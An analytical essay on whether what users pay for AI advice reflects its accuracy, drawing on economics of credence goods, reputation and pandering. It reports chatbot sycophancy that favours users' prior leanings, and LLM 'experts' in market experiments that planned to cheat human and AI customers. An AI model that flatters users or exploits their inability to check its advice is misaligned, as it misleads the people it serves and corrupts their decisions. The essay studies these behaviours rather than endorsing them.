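# Whether users' willingness to pay for AI advice tracks its actual reliability

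## What it would mean for payment to track the reliability of advice

People pay for advice from artificial intelligence (AI) through subscriptions and usage fees. They also show that they value it by returning to the same chatbot when others are easy to switch to. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite company figures that put OpenAI's ChatGPT at 900 million weekly users by February 2026. They list personal life, money, job searches, medicine and law among the things people ask chatbots about. Economists have long studied how people buy advice, mostly from human experts. AI raises on a new scale their question of whether what people pay for advice, or how often they return for more, depends on how often the advice is right.

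Whether payment tracks reliability matters to anyone who has to judge an AI adviser without being able to check every answer. Such an overseer might be a regulator, a developer's safety team or an employer choosing software for its staff. Overseers can grade a sample of answers, but grading is expensive, and on hard questions they may not know the right answer. Users' payments could be a cheaper source of evidence. Millions of users have tried the product on their own problems, and if they keep paying, perhaps the advice is good. People judge plumbers and restaurants this way, and it works when buyers can tell good from bad and pay for the difference.

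*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to get a piece of advice or access to an adviser. *Reliability* is how often and how consistently an adviser gives correct advice on the questions people ask it, and *perceived reliability* is how reliable the user believes the adviser is. A *market signal* is anything that buyers' behaviour reveals, such as prices, subscriptions, market share, repeat use or ratings.

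*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a sycophantic answer may still be factually accurate. For example, a user with a sound business plan gets correct advice from a chatbot that praises every plan. Researchers therefore have to detect sycophancy by looking at how answers change with the user's opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which way they were leaning on a decision before they talked to a chatbot. They found that the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it.

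### Reliability is more than a benchmark score

Developers usually report an AI model's accuracy as the share of test questions it answers correctly on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can score well on this measure and still answer inconsistently. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models on each question several times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on every try. Their scores on this stricter measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

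These figures do not carry over directly to ordinary use, because the authors built the test from questions that at least one model in a panel of five had already failed. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The same model is therefore more reliable for someone who never uploads a picture than for someone who uploads one every day, so the definition of reliability has to mention the questions people ask.

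Consistency also differs from average accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency by running each task many times, taking the share p of runs that succeed, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. Suppose one adviser always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, while a second solves every task half the time. Both are 50% accurate, but the first has a consistency score of 1 and the second a score of 0. A user can learn which tasks to trust the first adviser with, but the second is equally likely to fail on any of them. The paper counts consistency as one part of reliability, along with robustness to small changes in the question, safety, and what it calls predictability, meaning whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

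The severity of the errors matters too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of this work, notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so two advisers with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage.

### What a piece of advice is worth

A single probability of being right is a simplification, then, but it is enough to put a price on advice. Take a yes/no decision in which both answers are equally likely to be correct. Let S, the stake, be the difference in money between deciding correctly and deciding wrongly. Someone who guesses is right half the time and so gains S/2, on average, over the bad outcome. Someone who follows an adviser with accuracy p gains pS. The advice is worth the difference:

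value of advice = (p − ½) × S

An adviser who is never wrong is worth half the stake, because guessing already earns the other half on average. An adviser no more accurate than a coin flip is worth nothing. The formula assumes the buyer cares only about the average payoff; someone who dislikes risk might bid somewhat differently.

One of the thirty tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann gave their participants fits the formula exactly. The participant guesses the result of a fair coin flip, winning $3 if right and $1 if wrong, and can first bid for a hint that has a 60% chance of being correct. The stake is the $2 difference between the prizes, so the hint is worth (0.6 − 0.5) × $2, or $0.20. Someone who guesses without the hint expects to win $2.00, while someone who follows it expects $2.20 before paying for it. Participants could bid up to $1.00, which is what a perfect hint would be worth.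 A participant who bids $0.50 is offering what a hint that is correct 75% of the time would be worth.

Even odds are a special case of the formula in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026), which values advice at the reward multiplied by the gap between the adviser's chance of being right and the buyer's own chance without help, or at zero if the gap is negative. In their experiment, people guess the colour of a ball drawn from a jar. If seven balls in ten are green, a person who always says green is right 70% of the time, so advice that is right 69% of the time is worth nothing. With six green balls in ten, the same advice is worth 9% of the reward. The price a sensible buyer would pay therefore depends on the buyer's knowledge as well as the adviser's accuracy, and a specialist may be right to refuse advice that a beginner should buy.

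Asking people what they would pay is a poor way to find out, because they lose nothing by answering carelessly or strategically. Experimenters, including Bregolin and colleagues, often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism instead. The participant names a bid and a computer draws a random price. If the price is at or below the bid, the participant buys at that price; otherwise there is no sale. The bid determines whether the participant buys but not the price, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value. The instructions in *Supervised Machine Learning for Eliciting Individual Demand* (2019) illustrate this with a soft drink that is worth $3 to the buyer. Someone who bids $4 risks having to buy it at $3.50, and someone who bids $2 risks missing the chance to buy it at $2.50. The procedure elicits an honest bid, but the belief behind that bid can still be wrong.

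### How the worse adviser can earn more

Suppose $100 is at stake and two advisers are available. Adviser A is right 90% of the time but sounds dry and hesitant, and users think it is right 70% of the time. Adviser B is right 60% of the time but sounds confident, and users think it is right 80% of the time.

| | Actual accuracy | What the advice is worth | Accuracy users believe in | What users bid |
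|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 90% | $40 | 70% | $20 |
| Adviser B | 60% | $10 | 80% | $30 |

The users correctly apply the right formula, but to wrong beliefs, so they bid more for the worse adviser. If each adviser charges $15, a user who buys from only one will choose B, expecting to gain $15, but will lose $5 on average. The same user would have gained $25 on average by buying from A. An overseer who saw only the sales figures would wrongly rank B above A.

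Wrong beliefs are not even necessary. People may enjoy hearing that they are right, and that enjoyment is worth something to them whatever it does for their decisions. Write q for the adviser's perceived accuracy and h for the money value of the pleasure of being agreed with. The bid becomes

bid = (q − ½) × S + h

Now suppose users know both accuracies exactly, the stake is $2, and B's agreeable manner is worth $0.70 to them while A's manner is worth nothing. They bid $0.80 for A and $0.90 for B. At a stake of $100, they bid $40 for A and $10.70 for B. The bids are equal at a stake of about $2.33, where A's advantage in accuracy is worth the same $0.70 as B's manner. On this model, flattery distorts demand most when the stakes are low, as they probably are in much everyday chatbot use.

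For some users h will be negative, because they find flattery grating. Agreement might instead raise q, if a user who already leans towards yes takes a yes as a sign of competence. A bid alone cannot show whether agreement worked through h or q, though the two call for different remedies. Publishing an adviser's track record could correct q but would not change h. Bregolin and colleagues cite evidence that the wish to have one's beliefs confirmed can matter as much as accuracy in people's choice of information, so the extra term matters in practice.

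### The links from accuracy to market success

An overseer can learn about an adviser's reliability from demand only if four conditions hold in sequence. Users' beliefs about the adviser must follow its actual reliability, and their payments must follow those beliefs. The payments of many users must then add up to a market signal that preserves the information, and the overseer must interpret that signal correctly.

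Users' beliefs about an adviser's reliability depend on feedback. A programmer who runs a suggested piece of code finds out at once whether it works. Investors and patients have a harder time judging advice, as Bregolin and colleagues observe, because investment returns vary too much to show whether a strategy was sound, and nobody sees what a different treatment would have done. Economists call a product an *experience good* if the buyer learns its quality by using it, and a *credence good* if the buyer cannot judge it even then. Even with good feedback, many users would rank two advisers wrongly by chance. A user who checks twenty answers from an adviser with 90% accuracy will find no mistakes about one time in eight, while a user who checks twenty from an adviser with 97% accuracy will find at least one mistake nearly half the time.

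What people pay for advice can differ from what they believe it is worth, even when they know how accurate it is. In an experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people could buy hints of a stated accuracy. Most bought at least one hint that was right 55% of the time, or even 52.5%, although hints that weak were not worth their cost. When the hints were right 73% of the time, the best plan was to buy three, but 81% of people bought fewer. The paper suggests curiosity as one possible reason for the overbuying. With errors like these, people might still pay more for more accurate advisers, but the differences in what they pay would be too small. An overseer could then use payments to tell which of two products is more accurate, but not whether a product is accurate enough for use in a hospital.

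Experiments that record only bids and accuracy can show that payment didn't track reliability, but not why. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, sold participants stock-price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. Participants bid most for the algorithmic forecasts, which were no more accurate than the others, and overpaid as a result. They may have overestimated the accuracy of these forecasts or valued something else about them.

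Adding up individual payments loses more information. A subscription has a posted price, so a subscriber paying $20 a month may value the service at $21 or $500. The same fee may cover coding help, image generation and companionship as well as advice. Competition pulls prices down towards the cost of supply, so an excellent adviser with close rivals can be very cheap. Users who pay nothing appear only in counts of how often they return.

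The overseer's inference then depends on whether an unreliable adviser would have sold noticeably worse. If a chatbot has a large market share because it comes installed on every phone, an unreliable one would have sold about as well, so the share is no evidence of reliability. The inference also weakens with each step between reliability and the market signal. Suppose reliability correlates at 0.7 with perceived reliability, perceived reliability at 0.7 with payment, and payment at 0.7 with the market signal, with each link adding its own unrelated noise. These correlations are strong by the standards of social science, but reliability and the market signal then correlate at only 0.34, and differences in reliability account for about 12% of the variation in the signal.

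### Across advisers, across tasks and over time

Payment could track reliability in one respect but not in another, and which respect matters depends on the overseer's job. An employer choosing between two chatbots wants to know whether people pay more for the more accurate one when both do the same work. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment measured this kind of preference by asking participants after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The choice took effect for a small random group.

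A regulator deciding whether the public can safely use a chatbot for medical questions would instead want to know whether people rely on it less where it is less accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants, before each decision, whether they would rather have an AI conversation about that task or save it for another. Participants asked for help more often on complex tasks and on tasks with an objectively correct answer. This shows that people turn to AI for tasks it could get right, which are not necessarily the tasks it does get right. Differences in stakes also complicate comparisons across tasks. By the formula, a person should pay ten times as much for an adviser who is right 60% of the time on a $1,000 decision as for one who is right 90% of the time on a $25 decision, so heavy spending on legal or medical advice may reflect only how much is at stake.

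A safety team can use payment to monitor a product after an update only if payment changes when reliability does. Raw sales figures are a poor guide, since advertising, habit and price cuts can keep subscriptions growing while the answers get worse. An A/B test is a cleaner comparison, in which a company gives two versions of the product to random groups of users over the same weeks and compares how they behave. But the test can detect a fall in accuracy only if users notice it before the test ends.

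## Theory of when prices and reputations reveal the quality of advice

Advice is awkward to sell because buyers cannot judge it without hearing it, and once they have heard it they have no need to pay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. He suggested that buyers might go by the average value of similar information they had bought before, but warned that they would then make poor choices about what to buy, because the same information is worth different amounts to different people.

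AI companies avoid part of the problem by selling access to future answers to subscribers who have already seen past ones. But these subscribers are still relying on the average value of past answers, as Arrow described. For example, someone may pay for a chatbot's legal advice only because its cooking advice was good.

Later economists, including Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer in the 1980s and Dirk Bergemann and Alessandro Bonatti more recently, modelled information for sale as a signal. The buyer values the signal by how much it improves a decision on average, as in the formula (p − ½) × S. These models usually assume that the buyer knows p, the signal's accuracy.

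Some models of AI pricing make a similar assumption. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, study how much a profit-seeking company should spend on training a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot. In their model, each customer has a minimum standard of quality and buys if and only if the LLM meets it, so demand rises with quality by construction. This simplification is reasonable for studying training budgets, but it can't be evidence that users pay for reliability. To find out whether they do, we need to ask how buyers could learn p.

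### When the user finds out

Phillip Nelson distinguished in 1970 between search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods. According to Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, economists have since used the term in two ways. Some apply it to services like car repair, where customers can see that the car works again but not whether they needed the new engine. Others apply it to goods like organic food, where buyers can't observe the benefit at all. AI advice can be a credence good in either sense, depending on the question.

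| Advice | What the user sees afterwards | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Whether it runs, within seconds | A security hole, or an error that appears only in rare cases |
| A tax return | Perhaps an audit or a penalty, months or years later | A deduction the user could have claimed |
| A medical opinion | Whether the symptoms go away | Whether they would have gone away without treatment |
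| Advice on a quarrel | How the other person reacts | How that person would have reacted to a different approach |

Code comes closest to an experience good. Advice on a quarrel is close to a pure credence good, since the user sees only one version of events and people may disagree about what a good outcome would have been. If a programmer renews a subscription because the code works, the renewal provides no evidence about the quality of the advice on quarrels.

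Users are also more likely to discover some errors than others. A tax office will look for mistakes that cost it money, but it may never tell a taxpayer about a missed deduction. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe the same pattern in repairs. A customer may need a minor or a major repair and may get either one. The car works afterward unless the customer needed the major repair and got the minor one, so customers discover that mistake but not that they paid for a major repair they didn't need.

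### What happens when buyers cannot tell

If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones before paying, they will offer a price that reflects the average. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this can destroy a market. In his example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so a sale could benefit both. But only owners whose cars are worth less to them than the price will sell. At a price of 1, the cars on offer have an average quality of ½, so buyers value them at ¾ on average and won't pay 1. Nobody trades at a lower price either, because owners of the better cars stop selling and the average quality falls in proportion to the price.

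A similar problem could arise for AI advice. Suppose half the advisers give accurate advice worth $40 and half give advice worth $10. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $25. If accurate advice costs $30 to supply, the accurate advisers will leave, and buyers will then pay only $10.

The market for AI advice has not disappeared. Chatbots are cheap or free to try, and users learn something about them by trying. But as Akerlof argued, when buyers judge a product by the average quality of its group, most of the reward for one seller's better quality goes to the whole group. A developer that makes its medical answers more accurate may mainly increase trust in chatbots generally, including its competitors'.

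### How repeat business can keep sellers honest

The strongest reason to expect good advice from a market is that sellers want their customers to come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this motive is enough to keep sellers honest. They assumed that courts don't enforce promises about quality, but that buyers discover quality after one period and tell each other immediately. A seller who cheats therefore makes one period's extra profit and then loses every customer who wanted good quality.

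Even under these favourable assumptions, sellers may cheat. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, honest sellers make no profit on their customers and lose nothing when those customers leave. To keep sellers honest, the price has to include a premium that makes customers worth keeping.

Rasmusen and Perri (2000), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, give a simple version of the condition. Let P be the price per period, H the cost of supplying good quality, L the cost of supplying poor quality and r the interest rate per period. An honest seller earns P − H every period, which is worth (P − H)/r today. A cheat earns P − L once, at the end of the first period. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

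(P − H)/r ≥ (P − L)/(1 + r)

which is the same as

P ≥ H + r(H − L).

Suppose accurate answers cost a chatbot company $15 per subscriber each month and careless answers cost $5. With an interest rate of 1% a month, a price of $15.10, less than 1% above the cost of accurate answers, is enough to protect quality. An honest company earns ten cents a month from each subscriber, which is worth $10 today if it continues forever. One month of cheating would bring in $10.10 at the end of the month, which is also worth $10 today.

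This result depends on subscribers finding out within a month. Suppose instead that a subscriber who gets careless answers notices and leaves with probability d each month, without telling anyone else. The same reasoning gives

P ≥ H + (r/d)(H − L).

The necessary premium rises to $1 if one subscriber in ten notices each month, $10 if one in a hundred does, and $100 if one in a thousand does. If nobody ever notices, no price is high enough. Repeat business could therefore work well for code but hardly at all for advice on quarrels, even when the same company provides both.

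Klein and Leffler noted that the premium would have to be higher if buyers shared information imperfectly or if new, uninformed buyers kept arriving, as they do in a fast-growing market. Their argument also requires a limit on how much a cheating firm can expand before buyers notice. At an interest rate of 5% per period, a price high enough to deter cheating exists as long as cheating doesn't raise the firm's output by more than 20 times what it would otherwise produce. This condition is less likely to hold for AI, because a chatbot company with spare computing capacity can take on customers faster than a factory can.

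Buyers also have to know the sellers' costs, as Rasmusen and Perri point out. A $20 subscription includes a $5 premium if good answers cost $15 to supply, but none if they cost $25. Few users know what it costs to supply good answers from a given chatbot.

Even when repeat business keeps quality high, demand may not show which seller is best. In Rasmusen and Perri's model, established firms keep their customers because buyers expect good quality from them. A newcomer offering the same quality at a lower price attracts nobody, because buyers expect it to cheat on quality. An overseer could conclude that the established firms are reliable, but not that the newcomer is worse.

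### Competition without repeat business

Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, argues that the market can discipline sellers even if customers never return. In the model, every seller charges the same price, as rival chatbots might charge the same monthly fee, and chooses a level of quality. The buyer gets an imperfect impression of each product and picks the one that seems best, provided it seems good enough.

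A seller who cuts quality is less likely to make the best impression, and more rivals strengthen this effect. If good impressions are informative enough, competition among many sellers leads them all to supply high quality, even though any single impression is unreliable. If impressions are too noisy, buyers buy nothing, no matter how many sellers there are.

In Wolitzky's equilibrium, competition keeps all the active sellers reliable, which is good for buyers. But these sellers all choose the same quality, so luck determines which one wins a particular buyer, and an overseer could not use market shares to rank their products by reliability.

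The model also assumes that better quality makes a better impression. If a confident manner impresses buyers more than accuracy does, the same competition will reward confidence. Because the price is fixed, sellers can't undercut each other. In Klein and Leffler's model, undercutting would remove the profit that makes honesty worthwhile.

### When a high price is a sign of quality

Besides rewarding honest sellers, a high price can help buyers identify good ones, if bad sellers would not profit from charging the same. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed how a new product's opening price, together with heavy advertising, can signal quality in this way. A good product wins repeat sales, so its seller can recover launch costs that the seller of a bad product could not.

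Kyle Bagwell and Michael Riordan showed in 1991 that a high price can also signal quality when good products cost more to make. Suppose a good research report costs $20 to produce and a bad one costs nothing. If buyers believe a report is good, 100 of them will buy it at $30 and 40 will buy it at $50. The good seller earns $1,000 at the lower price and $1,200 at the higher one. A bad seller that passed as a good one would earn $3,000 at $30 but only $2,000 at $50. If the bad seller can make $2,500 by openly selling a cheap report, it will copy the $30 price but not the $50 price. Buyers can then trust the $50 price, because charging it means giving up sales, and the seller with lower production costs loses more profit on each lost sale.

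AI advice might fit this pattern, since larger models need more computing for each answer. But extra computing raises the cost whether or not it makes the advice more accurate.

If good advice costs no more to supply than bad advice, the signal depends on how many buyers can tell the difference. Return to the accurate adviser whose advice is worth $40 and the poor one whose advice is worth $10, and suppose neither has any costs. Let x be the share of buyers who can tell them apart. The poor adviser can sell openly to everyone at $10. It can also pose as accurate and charge a higher price P, but then it sells only to the share 1 − x who can't tell. It has no reason to pose as accurate if

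(1 − x) × P ≤ $10.

If half the buyers can tell good advice from poor, the accurate adviser can charge up to $20 without attracting imitators. If one in ten can, it can charge about $11. If none can, it can charge no more than the poor adviser, because buyers would have no reason to believe that a higher price meant better advice. The accurate adviser's price never falls below its rival's in this example, so an overseer could use prices to rank the two. But the price gap depends on how many buyers can recognise good advice, and it could be tiny even though the accurate adviser's advice is worth four times as much.

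Companies can also signal quality by spending money they can't recover. Rasmusen and Perri consider a market where some firms can supply good quality more cheaply than others and buyers can't tell which firms they are. The efficient firms identify themselves by spending at least as much as a dishonest firm could earn before buyers found out. In the chatbot example with a price of $15.10, that would be $10.10 per subscriber.

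AI companies spend heavily on training, which some users may take as a sign of quality. The spending is a sign of reliability only if the investment would lose its value if the advice turned out to be unreliable. If users would keep returning to an inaccurate chatbot because they enjoy talking to it, the spending doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### When markets for credence goods work

Repeat business and price signals both depend on buyers eventually learning something about quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer asked what happens when buyers rely on an expert both to diagnose a problem and to fix it. The expert can do too little, do more than necessary, or charge for work not done. They found that market prices can make experts honest at no extra cost if

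- customers are alike in how likely they are to have a serious problem and how much they value a solution;
- customers are committed to accepting treatment once the expert has made a diagnosis;
- and the expert is liable for solving the problem, or customers can verify which treatment they received, or both.

Verifiability protects customers through profit margins. Suppose a minor repair costs the mechanic $2 and a major one costs $6. A mechanic who charges $3 and $7 makes $1 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. Customers who know the costs can see this from the prices, so they avoid mechanics with unequal margins. Liability protects customers more directly, because the mechanic has to fix the car. With neither protection, the mechanic always does the minor repair and charges for the major one. Customers expect this, so they either pay a low price for a service that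 often fails or stay away.

A flat chatbot subscription fails the equal-margin test. A hard question may need much more computing than an easy one, but the company charges the same for both, so it has a reason to use too little computing on the hard one. Charging for each unit of computing can instead give it a reason to sell longer and more elaborate answers than users need. In either case, users may be unable to verify how much computing went into an answer or judge how much it needed.

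Liability is also hard to establish. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that medical treatments can fail by chance, that a court can't easily measure pain, and that patients may misreport their results. With AI advice, a court would also have to determine whether the user followed it properly.

The commitment condition also fails, because a user can put the same question to another chatbot almost for free. This can help buyers. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, cheap second opinions let some experts specialise in minor problems and diagnose honestly, because customers take any expensive recommendation elsewhere. But this outcome requires liability, because without it a second expert has the same reason as the first to do too little. Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023), in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, find that even with both liability and verifiability, experts will sometimes use an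 expensive treatment on a minor problem if their own costs may be either high or low.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory with 936 participants, who played sellers and customers over 16 rounds. In the basic version, where customers could neither choose nor recognise their sellers, liability raised the share of possible trades that took place from 45% to 82%. It raised efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved, from 18% to 84%. Verifiability had almost no effect, and efficiency was 16% when it was the only protection. Sellers rarely set equal-margin prices, which would have shown customers that the sellers had no reason to cheat.

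In the version with neither protection, customers earned an average of 1.00 units per round, but they could have earned 1.6 by never buying. They did react to failures they could see. In the versions without liability, they bought 57% of the time after a successful treatment and 32% after a failed one. But they kept making purchases that lost them money on average. Letting customers choose among sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it hardly improved efficiency unless sellers were liable. An overseer who watched only the number of sales might have mistaken the growth in demand for a rise in quality.

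### Algorithms in credence-good markets

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studies LLMs in the same kind of market. When LLMs played both experts and customers in single-round markets without liability, they made no successful trades, because the experts planned to cheat and the customers didn't trust them. Human customers were less likely to approach LLM experts than human ones in the versions without liability. The LLM experts still earned more than human experts, at the customers' expense.

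In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), repeated play changed the amount of trade more than the experts' honesty. OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 model played every role in the 16-round markets. Most customers entered the market over time as prices fell. They paid attention to low prices, but not to whether margins gave experts a reason to cheat. Experts kept trying to cheat unless instructed to care about others' payoffs, and letting customers recognise individual experts made little difference. If AI agents start to buy advice for people, their purchases could be even weaker evidence of quality than human purchases.

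Concern for reputation can make advice less accurate. In an experiment with 300 people, reported in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, Erlei and Meub (2024) offered experts an algorithm that could raise their diagnostic accuracy to 90%. Without it, skilled experts were right 75% of the time and less skilled experts 50%. The skilled experts were less likely to buy the algorithm, apparently because turning it down let them show customers that they didn't need it. This difference disappeared in a follow-up where the experts had no future customers to impress.

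Erlei let human experts delegate decisions to an LLM and choose whether it should pursue the expert's own profit or the benefit of everyone in the market. When customers could see this choice, they rewarded honesty by favouring the experts who had chosen the general benefit, and the market became highly efficient even without liability or verifiability. The gains vanished when the choice was hidden. The experiment guaranteed that what customers saw was true, but a company's own description of its chatbot's goals could be *cheap talk*, meaning statements that cost the speaker nothing and that listeners can't verify. Erlei suggests that regulation may be necessary before customers can rely on such disclosures.

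## Theory of why advisers tell buyers what they want to hear

In Klein and Leffler's model, reputation keeps sellers honest because buyers leave when they discover poor quality. Buyers who can't check advice may instead judge an adviser by whether the advice sounds right to them, so the adviser has a reason to tell them what they already believe. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*, similarly separates models in which concern for reputation makes sellers work harder from those in which it makes them pander. Pandering can occur even when buyers are rational and want only the truth.

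### When the grader already has an opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied workers whose performance employers can't measure objectively. For example, a manager might ask a worker to estimate how many units of a new product will sell. The manager wants to reward effort but can't observe it, so she bases the worker's pay on how close his estimate is to her own. This encourages effort, because a worker who researches the question will usually get closer to the truth, and the manager's estimate is probably near the truth too. But it also encourages the worker to guess what the manager thinks. If his research suggests 140 units and he has heard that the manager expects 100, he will report a number in between.

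A worker can tell the manager what the manager wants to hear only if the worker knows something about the manager's opinion. Otherwise the worker's own finding is also the best guess of the manager's, so the worker does best to report it honestly. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honest reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that with the right contract, the worker both makes the effort and tells the truth.

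AI developers do something similar in *preference tuning*, when they train a model further on people's judgements of which answers they prefer. A person who can't check an answer may compare it with their own opinion, as the manager does. Hiding that opinion from the model would remove the incentive to agree, but users often reveal their opinions in how they word their questions.

### Why a rational buyer rewards agreement

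Prendergast's manager deliberately pays for agreement, but other buyers may reward it without meaning to, because agreement is evidence of competence. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro based their 2006 model of media bias on this idea.

A buyer thinks state A is 70% likely and state B is 30% likely. The adviser is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or an ordinary adviser, who is right 80% of the time. The buyer expects an honest report and will never learn which state is true.

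An expert reports A whenever A is true, which is 70% of the time. An ordinary adviser reports A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The buyer can now work out how likely the adviser is to be an expert:

- after a report of A, 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62) = 53%;
- after a report of B, 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 44%.

The buyer is reasoning correctly, since experts report A more often than ordinary advisers do. But suppose an ordinary adviser's evidence points to B. The probability that B is true is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%, so the honest report is B. The buyer, however, would put the chance that the adviser is an expert at 53% after hearing A and only 44% after hearing B, so an adviser whose future sales depend on that reputation will report A.

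Now suppose that the buyer learns the truth with probability q. A correct report raises the chance that the adviser is an expert to 1 / (1 + 0.8), or 56%. An incorrect report lowers it to zero, because experts are never wrong. An ordinary adviser with evidence for B can therefore expect these reputations on average:

| Report | If the buyer never learns the truth | If the buyer learns the truth |
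|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | 44.1% | 0.632 × 55.6% = 35.1% |
| A (dishonest) | 53.0% | 0.368 × 55.6% = 20.5% |

An honest adviser gains 14.6 percentage points if the buyer learns the truth and loses 8.9 points otherwise. If q is the probability that the buyer learns the truth, honesty benefits the adviser on average when q × 14.6 is greater than (1 − q) × 8.9, which requires q to exceed about 38%. An expert with evidence for B knows that B is true, so they benefit from honesty once q exceeds about 14%.

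If ordinary advisers start hiding their evidence, buyers will come to expect it, and a report of A will impress them less. When the truth almost never comes out, ordinary advisers in the example end up saying A 70% of the time, as often as experts do. They get there by reporting A in about one in five cases where their evidence favors B. Their overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, but when B is true it falls from 80% to 63%, so most of the harm is to buyers whose first belief was wrong. An overseer who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss this harm.

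Gentzkow and Shapiro concluded that media bias should be smaller when audiences get independent evidence about the truth. Competition can provide that evidence, since one outlet may expose another's error. Suppose that, in the example, each rival has a separate 15% chance of revealing the truth. Two rivals raise q to 28%, which isn't enough, but three raise it to 39%. Rivals don't help in this way if they can't discover the truth either, as with most advice on a quarrel.

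### What an adviser leaves out even when the truth emerges

In *Reputational Cheap Talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) assume the buyer always learns the truth after hearing the advice. They find that advisers who want to look accurate still can't be fully honest, except in special cases.

In their simplest model, which has two states and an adviser who doesn't know their own ability, the adviser is honest only if the buyer's initial confidence is no higher than the adviser's average accuracy. The average accuracy in the example above is 90%, halfway between the expert's and the ordinary adviser's. So a buyer who is 70% sure of A will get an honest report if the truth always comes out. Now suppose the buyer is 95% sure of A and the adviser's evidence points to B. The adviser should still think A is 68% likely, and will say A because it is more likely to prove correct. The buyer remains at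 least 95% sure and never hears the evidence that should have reduced this to 68%.

Real evidence also varies in strength. In the examples that Ottaviani and Sørensen emphasise, advisers shift their reports towards what the buyer expects, because an extreme prediction suggests poor information. Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), found that an adviser could credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength, so buyers learn only slowly how good the adviser is. If advisers know their own ability and buyers take their stated beliefs at face value, advisers instead exaggerate to seem better informed, because better-informed people tend to hold more extreme beliefs. Concern for reputation could therefore make advice overconfident as well as agreeable.

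Ottaviani and Sørensen are less hopeful about competition than Gentzkow and Shapiro. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, advisers who have independent evidence and care about their relative reputations have the same incentives as they would alone. The two results are compatible because rivals help in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model by revealing the truth, which Ottaviani and Sørensen's buyers always learn anyway. A winner-take-all contest, however, may encourage advisers to stand out from each other.

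### Advice that looks self-serving

An honest adviser may also avoid giving good advice because a dishonest adviser would give the same advice. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that this can destroy a market. In their model, a mechanic can either tune up a car or replace its engine, and only the mechanic knows which it needs. Honest mechanics want to do the right repair, but dishonest ones always replace the engine. New customers can see what a mechanic did to earlier cars but not what those cars needed.

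Suppose the two problems are equally common, the right repair is worth $100 to the customer and the wrong one costs the customer $150. A mechanic who tunes up every car is right half the time, so customers lose $25 on average and will stay away if they expect this. Now suppose an honest mechanic would lose all future customers by replacing one more engine. If the mechanic cares enough about future business, he or she will tune up the next car whatever is wrong with it. Customers can foresee this, so they already stay away. A mechanic with a slightly better reputation would then also lose all future customers by replacing an engine, so the same argument applies. This continues until customers avoid every mechanic they have any reason to suspect.

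In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) argue that the problem arises when customers can stay away and anything useful the adviser does might look like the act of a bad one. Both conditions could apply to a chatbot that users suspect of earning commissions, which might then avoid recommending an expensive product even to someone who needs it. A complete collapse seems unlikely, though, because Ely and Välimäki found that such losses are avoidable when customers also have long-run goals, as subscribers do. Hiding the older part of a mechanic's record from customers is a poor remedy. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* shows that the market still fails if customers see a long stretch of recent history, and that it survives if they see a short stretch because they never learn enough to change their decisions.

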